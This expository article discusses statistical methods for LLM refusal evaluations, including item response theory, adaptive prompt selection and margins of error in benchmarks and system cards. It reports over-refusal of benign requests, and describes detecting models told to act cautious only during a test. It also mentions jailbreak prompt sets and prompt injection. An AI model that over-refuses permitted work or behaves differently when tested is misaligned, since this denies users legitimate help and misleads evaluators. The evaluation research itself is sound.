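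So far this resembles the advice to analyse only prompts whose outcome varies, because $P(1-P)$ is the variance between a model's rollouts. But the other factor, $a^2$, can matter more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark they studied, which makes $a^2$ vary about a hundredfold. A prompt that a model refuses 90% of the time has an information of 0.36 if its discrimination is 2, which is nearly six times the 0.06 for a prompt that the model refuses half the time but whose discrimination is 0.5.

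### Adaptive testing

No set of prompts can be well matched to every model, since a prompt that is balanced for a strict model will be one that lax models nearly always answer. Exam designers solve this with computerized adaptive testing, which picks each question according to the answers so far. For a language model it works like this:

1. Start by assuming that the model is average, with a trait of 0.
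2. Find the unused prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run that prompt and label the response.
4. Estimate the trait again from all the labels so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

The estimate in step 4 usually includes a prior, a starting assumption about how traits are distributed, because otherwise a single refusal would imply infinite strictness. Spagliardi and colleagues use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which adds 1 to the total information:

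$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_i a_i^2P_i(1-P_i)}}$$

Suppose every prompt has a discrimination of 2 and prompts of every difficulty are available. The first prompt has a difficulty of 0. The model refuses it, which raises the model's estimated trait to 0.52 and lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.75. The next prompt has a difficulty of 0.52. The model answers it, which lowers the estimate to 0.17 and the standard error to 0.59. After about 25 prompts, the standard error would be near 0.2.

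Adaptive testing requires someone to have already run the full set of prompts on many other models to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. It also gives each model a different test. To give every model the same test, an evaluator can instead choose a fixed subset of prompts with high information across the whole range of trait values.

### Variation across models and across rollouts

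Two extreme prompts show most clearly how IRT differs from a filter on one model's rollouts. Suppose we run both on 100 models. The 50 stricter models always refuse the first, the dividing prompt, and the 50 laxer models always answer it. Every model refuses the second, the coin-toss prompt, half the time.

| | Dividing prompt | Coin-toss prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with one rollout per model | 50 of 100 | About 50 of 100 |
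| Outcome varies across one model's rollouts | Never | For every model |
| Filter on one model's rollouts | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Discrimination under IRT | Very high | Zero |

The dividing prompt is excellent for ranking models because one response shows which half a model belongs to. The coin-toss prompt is useless for ranking because its refusal probability doesn't depend on the trait, so its information is zero even though $P(1-P)$ is as large as possible. A filter that keeps only prompts with variable outcomes would drop the dividing prompt and keep the coin-toss prompt.

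Real prompts can have discrimination close to zero. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a 2PL to results from about 6,500 models on MMLU. The estimated discrimination was zero on 121 of its 270 high-school mathematics questions, so results on those questions did nothing to separate these models.

With one response per model, the dividing prompt and the coin-toss prompt have about the same refusal rate. An evaluator can tell them apart only by checking whether the models that refuse each prompt also tend to refuse other prompts. An evaluator who just chose the prompts that split the models most evenly would rate the two as equal. Spagliardi and colleagues tested such a rule, adapted from a method called DISCO. It was clearly worse than adaptive testing on two of six benchmarks but about as good or better on the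 other four, so coin-toss prompts may be too rare in those four to worsen the rule's results much.

IRT and the filter agree more closely when the evaluator compares two versions of one model. If an update makes the model slightly stricter, its refusal rate will change far more on prompts it used to refuse about half the time than on prompts it almost always or almost never refused. The most useful prompts are then those that have variable outcomes for this model and high discrimination across models. This holds only if the update moves the model along the same trait that separates it from other models. An update that changes how the model responds to one kind of request, such as questions about medicines, may affect different prompts.

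### Adding repeated rollouts

IRT studies of language models mostly use one response per prompt, but the 2PL can also take counts. Takayama and Shimizu do this for correct answers, and the same approach works for refusals. If model $m$ refuses prompt $i$ in $r_{mi}$ of $K$ rollouts, the estimates are the values that maximize

$$\sum_{m,i}\left[\,r_{mi}\ln P_{mi} + (K-r_{mi})\ln(1-P_{mi})\,\right]$$

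More rollouts reduce the noise in each count, but they don't add models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the estimated difficulties and discriminations fell with the square root of the number of models. A hundred rollouts from each of ten models still provide only ten models for estimating whether a prompt separates strict models from lax ones.

The formula also treats $K$ rollouts of one prompt like single rollouts of $K$ separate prompts with the same difficulty and discrimination, which makes the trait estimate look more precise than it is. For the 25 balanced prompts with a discrimination of 2, ten rollouts of each multiply the calculated information by ten, so the calculated standard error falls from 0.2 to 0.06. But if the model always refuses about half of the 25 prompts and always answers the rest, the extra nine rollouts of each prompt only repeat the first result,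 and the correct standard error is still 0.2. If rollouts of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of prompts, the correct standard error would be about 0.18.

Exam designers face the same problem when several questions refer to one reading passage, because a student who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. They call such a group of questions a testlet. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, review the research on testlets and note that analyses which ignore the dependence tend to overstate the precision of a person's estimated ability. Their solution is to add a random effect for each combination of person and testlet. Treating a prompt as the testlet and its rollouts as the questions, a simple version is

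$$\ln\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}} = a_i(\theta_m-b_i)+\eta_{mi}$$

The new term, $\eta_{mi}$, allows a model to be stricter or laxer on one prompt than its general trait predicts. If the term's variance is zero, rollouts of a prompt are as good as separate prompts. The larger the variance, the less each extra rollout adds. An evaluator needs repeated rollouts to estimate this variance, as with the split between $V$ and $W$. Repeated rollouts also directly distinguish the dividing prompt from the coin-toss prompt.

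In *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages*, Yao (2019) simulated 2,000 people taking adaptive tests with passages and also concluded that ignoring the dependence overstates precision. However, the model with the extra term had the smallest calculated standard errors, so the simulation is weaker support than it seems. The arithmetic of the 25 prompts is a better reason for caution.

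A simpler fix is to leave the 2PL unchanged and correct the standard errors, which Takayama and Shimizu do by clustering. They cluster by prompt when calculating the standard error of a model's trait, and by model when calculating the standard error of a prompt's difficulty or discrimination.

Evaluators should also avoid mixing greedy labels with the share of sampled rollouts that are refusals. For 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had both whether the greedy answer was right and the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The greedy results usually produced higher ability estimates. Counting each model's most probable option as its answer removed much of the gap in average scores, although the two sources also used different prompt formats. A prompt's difficulty estimated from greedy refusals could likewise be wrong at temperature 1.

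### Fitting the model to safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models, ranging from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Five benchmarks contain harmful requests. The other three test over-refusal, truthfulness and how models handle health questions that could be harmful in context. Each model responded once to each prompt at temperature 0.

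They dropped prompts that every model passed or every model failed, along with a few that had no valid answers. This removed only 188 prompts, or 3.6%, whereas a filter on one model's rollouts can easily remove 90%, as in the earlier 400-prompt example. The difference arises because most prompts that are constant for one model are passed by some models and failed by others in a large group. When building fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped prompts whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models per benchmark, that rule also removes only prompts on which all the models agree.

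With too few models, a prompt can look better than it is. If a prompt happens to split the models perfectly by strictness, a steeper curve always fits better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by dividing their models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench.

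This is regression to the mean, but across models instead of rollouts. The fix was regularization, here by adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. With it, 68% of the best-looking prompts' advantage on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench carried over to other models, so a quarter to a third was still lost.

Noisy labels also weaken the estimates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran models on the same prompts, a typical model's labels changed on 2.8% of the prompts in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a stable classifier, and on 25% of those in TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA judge scores an answer by its similarity to reference answers, so a small change in wording can move the score across the threshold. The causes of label changes include the provider that serves the model, the judge and the small amount of randomness left in greedy decoding.

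If these differences came from random errors spread evenly over all prompts, a 25% disagreement would mean that about 15% of labels were wrong in each run, which would halve the information from a balanced prompt. A 2.8% disagreement would reduce it by only about 6%. In practice, the errors probably cluster on borderline prompts, which adaptive testing tends to choose.

### How many prompts are enough to rank models?

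Both groups tested short versions of the benchmarks on models that they hadn't used to estimate the difficulties and discriminations. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at a time and compared the models' rankings on the short test and the full benchmark. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen prompts that reached a correlation of 0.90, the correlation from the better of two random methods with the same number of prompts, and the largest test for which adaptive selection was still ahead.

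| Benchmark | All prompts | Adaptive prompts for 0.90 | Random, same number | Adaptive still ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 |

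On four of the benchmarks, adaptive testing cut the number of prompts by between 80% and 99.9% and clearly beat random selection. SafetyBench and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, and on WMDP the "safe" result is a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology, so those two rows provide little evidence about refusals.

On HarmBench, random prompts did slightly better than adaptively chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models differ too little on this benchmark for the choice of prompts to matter. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000. One possible reason is that the researchers had only 29 models for SafetyBench and used 19 of them to estimate two numbers for each of 11,435 prompts. But adaptive testing worked on WMDP, which had equally few models.

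Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a different result on HarmBench. Ten adaptively chosen prompts recovered the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and the rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94. They tested more than twice as many models and mainly measured the error in the score, so both findings can be right. The advantage fell to 4–21% with 25 prompts, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

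Random selection catches up with adaptive selection as the sample grows because a benchmark contains a limited number of highly discriminating prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that on AIR-Bench, an adaptive test soon uses these up, while a larger random sample is likely to include some of them anyway.

Part of the agreement in such comparisons is automatic, because the short test's prompts also count toward the benchmark average being predicted. This overlap hardly matters for 6 prompts out of 5,694, but it helps any method that uses 63 out of 100. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes the overlap in earlier studies and avoids it by scoring predictions only on prompts that the short test couldn't include.

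The savings also don't account for first running every prompt on dozens of models. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse on many models or whose responses are expensive to judge. For a single evaluation or a short benchmark, they advise running all the prompts.

### Separating the safest models

When most models score near 100%, their raw scores barely differ. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave a safe response to more than 95% of prompts. In the fit by Spagliardi and colleagues, the traits of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, a spread of nearly five standard deviations. They present this as extra resolution among the safest models.

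Much of that range comes from the scale. A logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so small differences in score there become large differences in trait. In their example, the two scores are 0.957 and 0.999, which on 1,000 prompts means 43 unsafe responses against 1. The raw scores already separate those two models clearly. Among models with one or two unsafe responses each, a rerun could easily reverse the order, even on the stretched scale. Across all six benchmarks, ranking models by trait gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with correlations of at least 0.97.

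### More than one trait

The 2PL assumes that one trait explains the results, which on safety benchmarks is true at best within a single benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate trait for each of their eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to see how many underlying factors would explain the correlations among them. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed.

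Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). Scores on both sets were negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful (−0.67 to −0.77). A prompt that discriminates well on HarmBench may therefore identify models that refuse a lot in general, rather than models that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

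The method of scoring could also explain some of what separates the factors. The third factor consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching text. All four benchmarks in the strictness factor use a language model as the judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors only summarize the pattern and that nobody has validated them.

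Averaging benchmarks whose scores run in opposite directions can do more harm than choosing poor prompts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without adjustment, 25 adaptively chosen prompts recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that a high score meant strictness on all three. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing that one score raised the correlation for randomly selected prompts from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing prompts achieved.

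Both groups accept that one number isn't enough to describe a model. Spagliardi and colleagues note as a limitation that a model may resist direct harmful requests but not prompt injection, where it follows instructions hidden in other text. They suggest IRT models with several traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting traits separately when the benchmarks measure different ones. Before dropping prompts with low discrimination, an evaluator should check whether those prompts measure a different trait.

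### Prompts lose their value as models change

A prompt's discrimination depends on the group of models as much as on the prompt. A request that every model in the group refuses doesn't help rank them, but it could become one of the most useful prompts when a new family of models starts to answer it. A prompt that separates older models may no longer separate newer ones once developers have trained their models on similar requests.

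Spagliardi and colleagues say that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models they tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that their prompts will remain informative for future models. The newest Anthropic models in their study are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the first step in using their short tests on late-2026 models would be to run the full set on some of those models.

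Neither group tested this directly. They held out models at random, so a held-out model usually had close relatives among the models used for fitting. A harder test would be to estimate difficulties from older models and predict the results of newer ones, or to hold out all the models from one developer.

### Rankings and refusal rates

Prompts that rank models well can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a model refuses. An adaptive test tries to select prompts that the model refuses about half the time, so models that refuse 60% and 90% of the full set may both refuse about half of the prompts in their adaptive tests. The raw share refused is therefore almost useless as an estimate of the full-set rate, and the evaluator has to estimate the model's trait and convert it into that rate.

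Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this conversion with a curve fitted to the other models' results. Their fixed 25-prompt test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047 on a score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for random prompts. For contextual harm, the error was 0.065 with the fixed test and 0.067 with random prompts. An error of almost 5 percentage points may be acceptable for ranking models that differ widely, but it is too large to detect a change of 1 or 2 points.

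The conversion also assumes that the new model follows the usual pattern. Suppose that, in a set of 400 prompts, an update makes a model answer 12 requests about chemical weapons that it used to refuse, and changes nothing else. The refusal rate falls by 3 percentage points. If almost all models refuse those requests, an adaptive test will rarely choose any of them, so the estimated rate will usually stay the same. A random sample of 25 prompts would include at least one of the 12 about 54% of the time.

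Even for ordinary models, random selection can estimate absolute scores about as well as an IRT-based method. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods for shortening 70 text, multimodal and agent benchmarks. One of the methods was tinyBenchmarks, an earlier one based on IRT. On the 44 text benchmarks, a random 2% of the items gave an average error of 7.37 points, against 7.45 for tinyBenchmarks. With 20% of the items, the errors were 2.11 for random selection and 2.26 for tinyBenchmarks.

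Random samples occasionally produce much larger errors. Ling and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to succeed and fail on the same items. A random sample that is too easy raises nearly every model's score, so testing more models doesn't average the error away. This shared error matters a great deal for an absolute refusal rate but mostly cancels in a paired comparison.

Their own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few inexpensive models' scores are closest to their average scores on a larger pool. It reduced the error on text benchmarks to 6.27 points with 2% of the items and 1.73 with 20%. An evaluator could similarly check that several existing models refuse about as often on a subset as on the full set.

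Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using a short test for frequent checks during development, such as comparing training checkpoints. They point out that reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. The example of the 12 chemical-weapons requests is a reason to also run the full set from time to time.

### Prompts that models almost never fail

Fisher information measures how much a response helps to locate a model on the trait, regardless of how serious a failure would be. A request that a model refuses 99.9% of the time has an information of 0.004 at a discrimination of 2. An adaptive test would first choose a prompt that the model refuses half the time, which has 250 times as much information. Yet answering one in 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon could matter more than a large change in the refusal rate on borderline requests.

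Both groups also drop prompts that every model refuses, because those prompts can't help rank the current models. But a test without them wouldn't detect a new model that answered one. Even if 192 independent models each refused a prompt once, their average compliance rate on it could still be about 1.5%.

Easy prompts are useful within IRT too. A person-fit statistic can detect the unusual pattern of a model that fails easy prompts while passing difficult ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench with models whose system prompt told them to be as cautious as possible during a test. When the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, the statistic flagged 28 of 31 runs, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When the model was cautious on every prompt, the statistic flagged only 11 of 31, because the model looked like an ordinary strict one. These checks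 used 196 prompts covering the whole range of difficulty. A short adaptive test would contain few prompts that are easy for the model, so it would usually miss an unexpected failure on an easy prompt.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the resources saved by shorter tests to cover a wider range of benchmarks. Some of those resources could also go toward a separate list of severe requests, chosen for the harm that an answer could do. The evaluator would run every request on that list many times, whatever its discrimination.

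## What do published refusal evaluations do and report?

Researchers ran each prompt between one and eight times in the recent evaluations compared below that report this number. Few of the evaluations include an error bar that accounts for the choice of prompts. System cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model, often omit even the number of prompts, though some of the changes they report are too large to be noise.

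The table covers *RefusalBench*, the XSTest experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, the matched harmful and harmless prompts of Zhang and colleagues, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models word their refusals. It also covers the main single-message tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the part of the document that presents the test.

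| Evaluation | Prompts | How chosen | Temperature | Rollouts per prompt | Judge | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench* | 141 | By rule, from protein databases | 0.7 | 5 | Majority of three models | Wilson intervals on all responses |
| *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* | 450 | All of XSTest | 0.6 | 8 | WildGuard | Standard deviation across rollouts |
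| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 100 harmful, 100 harmless on matching themes | 0 | 1 per run, 4–8 runs | GPT-5 mini | Range across runs |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | Only prompts that a classifier called unsafe | Not stated | 1 | GPT-5.5 | Judge checked on 100 responses |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Not stated | 16 policy areas, 7 languages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "±", not defined |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Not stated | Cases that earlier models handled badly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

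Zhang and colleagues measured how much results change on a rerun, which few refusal evaluations do. Even with greedy decoding, only 12–58% of responses were byte-identical between runs, and 1.0–4.3% of refusal labels changed. The changes nearly cancelled out in the averages. They report the full range of results instead of choosing one run, and they note that their bootstrap can't detect this kind of noise.

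The standard deviation in the XSTest experiment measures how far a single run typically falls from the average. The standard error of the eight-run average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Neither figure includes variation from the choice of prompts, but this hardly matters for the main result because the effect is so large. The experiment forced a base model, one without chat training, to begin its answer with "Okay". The model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe prompts with one version of this opening and to 0.2% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Even if the 200 unsafe prompts are treated as a sample from a wider population, the standard error of the higher figure is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

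### The older benchmarks today

XSTest was the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, according to *RefusalBench*, and its 250 safe prompts are hand-written. OR-Bench, a later over-refusal benchmark, has 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench tested 32 models from eight families and found that models with stronger safety alignment tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Recent models refuse almost none of XSTest's safe prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, ran each one once per model, and counted a refusal only if two judges from different model families agreed. Models refused 0.4–2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, which would be one to seven of the 250. A gap of two or three prompts between models could easily reverse on a rerun. Refusal rates differed more on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts,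 where they ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. On the harmful sets, they ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%.

Papers that use the same benchmark don't always use the same prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 602 HarmBench prompts, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues used 400. *Safety for Whom?* also uses 313 StrongREJECT prompts, the same number as Angell and colleagues, and 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. It checks each response for unsafe content with LlamaGuard and for refusal with WildGuard, then averages the results across the three benchmarks with equal weight. Each StrongREJECT prompt therefore counts more than six times as much as a WildJailbreak prompt.

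Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench and the other 68 from real conversations with chatbots. They kept only prompts that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe, which probably raised the refusal rate by removing requests whose harmfulness is debatable. On average, the 16 models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partially with 4%. The study used one rollout per prompt, which is sensible for estimating this average, but with only 200 prompts, a refusal rate of 79% for a single model has a margin of error of almost 6 points either side. The judge's labels for full, partial and non-compliance matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses.

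A safety filter blocked 2% of the requests in that study before any model could answer. On other prompts, filters account for most of the refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. An evaluator who counts both would report 23.6%. For the same model, Anthropic reports an over-refusal rate of 0.09% on its own harmless prompts, with the production filters off. The filters explain part of the gap between 23.6% and 0.09%. The model's own refusal rate of 6.2% is still about 70 times Anthropic's figure, and that difference must come mainly from the prompts and how the judges labeled the responses.

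### Five rollouts of 141 prompts

*RefusalBench* consists of 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with different target proteins. The benign version targets an ordinary human protein. The borderline version targets a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use version targets a toxin or a protein from an organism on a list of the most dangerous agents. The researchers fixed the prompts before testing any model. In May 2026 they ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

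The paper defines its headline rate in two ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while the results count direct refusals and indirect refusals, such as answers to a narrower question. The totals across all models are almost equal (30.4% and 30.2%), but reproducing one model's rate requires knowing which definition applies.

The intervals for individual models are too narrow because they are calculated as if all five responses to a prompt were independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the refusal rate is 75.0%, with an interval from 71.7% to 78.1% based on about 705 responses. The same paper contains evidence that repeated responses to a prompt rarely differ. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 received different labels on only 6 of 703 matched trials (0.85%). If the two models' runs are independent, this disagreement rate is at least the sum of their within-prompt variances,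 so $W$ averages at most about 0.004 per model, compared with a total variance, $R(1-R)$, of 0.19.

Responses to the same prompt therefore have a correlation of about 0.98, which gives a design effect of 4.9. The 705 responses carry about as much information as 144 independent ones, only slightly more than the number of prompts, and the interval should run from about 67% to 81%. The correction makes little difference to a comparison between 0.1% and 94.6%, but it would matter for two models 5 points apart.

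The same problem is more serious in a separate set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. The researchers required a refusal rate of at least 95%. Seven models refused in all 75 trials, for which the paper gives an interval from 95.1% to 100%. Using the number of prompts (15) as the sample size instead of the number of trials gives a lower bound of about 80%. Raising that bound to 95% would require 73 different prompts, all refused.

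The evidence is much stronger for an increase between two versions of Claude Opus, from a refusal rate of 75.0% for Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. *RefusalBench* applies McNemar's test to individual trials, of which 112 changed from an answer to a refusal and 1 changed the other way, giving a z-score of about 10. Comparing the majority label for each prompt is more defensible, and gives a z-score of 4.8, with 23 prompts changing to refusals and none changing to answers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in four million tries.

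Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while both versions refused every dual-use prompt. The researchers measure how well a model separates dual-use from benign prompts with Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign rate. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, at 0.787 (81.7% minus 3.0%), although it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.234. J counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is disputable because those prompts describe legitimate research.

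The paper also estimates that the odds of refusal are 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as for other companies' models. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 with standard errors clustered by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 with standard errors clustered by model. The wider interval is more appropriate for a claim about companies because the comparison uses four Anthropic models and 14 others.

Changing the system prompt can shift refusal rates by more than any of these margins. The researchers tested four alternative system prompts on five of the models, using 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models, but by between 27 and 87 points for the other three.

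### Choosing prompts by how models respond

The refusal rate depends on the prompt set's mix of topics, even when the set is built by fixed rules. On the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of structure-prediction tasks and 84% of enzyme-design tasks. Leaving out enzyme design would lower their average refusal rate from about 45% to 37%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every harmless biology question, and that the most cautious one still answered 75%. The wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous topics. In *RefusalBench*, by contrast, three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, so a general statement about how often models refuse legitimate biology questions would depend heavily on the set used.

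Builders who want a difficult benchmark often choose prompts by how existing models respond. Suppose a builder writes 10,000 harmless prompts, runs each once on five models, and keeps those that at least three of the five refuse. Suppose also that every model has a 1% chance of refusing each of 9,000 prompts and a 30% chance of refusing each of the other 1,000. Each model's refusal rate on the full pool is then 3.9%.

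About 163 prompts will pass the screen, nearly all of them from the group with a 30% refusal probability. The five models refused these prompts 64% of the time in the screening run, but on fresh rollouts their rate will fall to 30% because of regression to the mean. A new model that behaves exactly like them will also refuse 30%, so comparing it with the older models' 64% would show a large improvement that isn't real. Rerunning the older models on the finished set fixes that comparison, but 30% is still almost eight times the refusal rate on the original pool.

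Rerunning doesn't help if the models fail on different attacks. Suppose two equally safe models each always fail on the same 5% of attacks, but the two sets of attacks don't overlap. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first model will get a safety score of 0% and the second will get 100%.

OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 on conversations based on cases that existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more of these prompts than its predecessors do, but OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for the older models are expected.

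Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This checks whether Astra has only learned to resist familiar attacks, but the prompts still target the older models' weaknesses. The card gives 95% intervals for the refusal rates, but they can't correct for this bias in the prompts. To compare the models fairly, an evaluator could add attacks developed against Astra or draw requests from a source that doesn't depend on any model's answers.

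### Are differences between versions larger than the noise?

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the model's response didn't help with the requested harm. A response can count as harmless without being a refusal. The results with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer app, are:

| Harmless responses (%) | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
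|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt (API) | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 96.34 ± 0.16 | 94.67 ± 0.73 |
| With the prompt (claude.ai) | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 98.54 ± 0.14 | 99.53 ± 0.08 |

On the API, Fable 5.1 scored 2.27 points lower than Fable 5. The combined margin is $\sqrt{0.73^2+0.21^2}$, or 0.76 points, so the drop is about three times the margin. That is significant whether ± means a 95% interval or one standard error. Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison would probably have an even smaller error.

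The margins may be too small, though. Anthropic tested seven languages, and if each request appears in all seven, the responses aren't independent. A correlation of 0.5 between translations would give a design effect of 4, which doubles the margins and makes the combined margin 1.52 points. Anthropic doesn't define ±. The drop would still be significant if ± is a 95% interval, but not if it is a standard error.

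The sizes of the margins are also hard to explain. If ± marks a 95% confidence interval and the responses are independent, a margin of 0.73 points corresponds to about 3,600 responses and a margin of 0.21 points to about 26,000. Either Anthropic tested its newest model on far fewer responses than its predecessor, or it calculated the margins in some other way.

The drop doesn't appear on claude.ai, where the two models differ by 0.01 points. Anthropic attributes most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add detail meant to reduce harm, which the company's deliberately strict grading often marked as harmful. A more lenient judge might have found a smaller drop.

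Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on the API but gives no margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether the true rate is below 1% or below 0.01%. In the child-safety results, a score of 99.90% has a margin of 0.15 points, so the interval extends above 100%. A Wilson interval would have avoided both problems.

Anthropic's tests with longer conversations are much less precise. In the tests about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations (± 14), compared with 54% (± 14) for Claude Mythos 5. The 6-point difference is well within the 20-point margin of error for the difference, and Anthropic describes the models' performance as comparable. If the 14-point margins are at the 95% level, each would correspond to about 50 independent conversations. For a new test on influence operations, Anthropic does report the sample size, which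 is 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. Conversations from the same scenario are likely to go similarly, so the 160 conversations may be only as informative as far fewer independent ones.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the successors to these models on 9 November 2026. Scores from different Anthropic system cards aren't comparable, because the company updates the tests between releases, which changes earlier models' results.

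OpenAI gives no intervals for its difficult conversations, but the scores give some indication of how many prompts it used. On gore, GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.800, and the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, have 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585. The smallest set of prompts that fits all seven gore scores in the table is 65. With 65 prompts, these four scores would correspond to 52, 46, 39 and 38 safe responses.

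Sol's drop of 9 points comes from 6 more unsafe responses. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 7.5 points, so the drop is well within the noise. With pairing, the drop would be significant under the mid-p McNemar test only if at most 8 prompts changed label. Luna's drop of 21.5 points is 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, although one such result is less surprising when three new models are compared on eight categories. All three models' scores fell, even though the test should favor newer models because its prompts come from older models' failures. OpenAI describes gore as the only exception to otherwise similar performance, and the evidence for this is stronger for Terra and Luna than for Sol.

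### Sampling from real conversations

OpenAI also runs a test, called deployment simulation, that does not select prompts by difficulty. OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, replaces the last response in each with one from the new model, and labels the results automatically. The test measures violations of content policy instead of refusals, but an evaluator could use the same method to estimate over-refusal in ordinary use.

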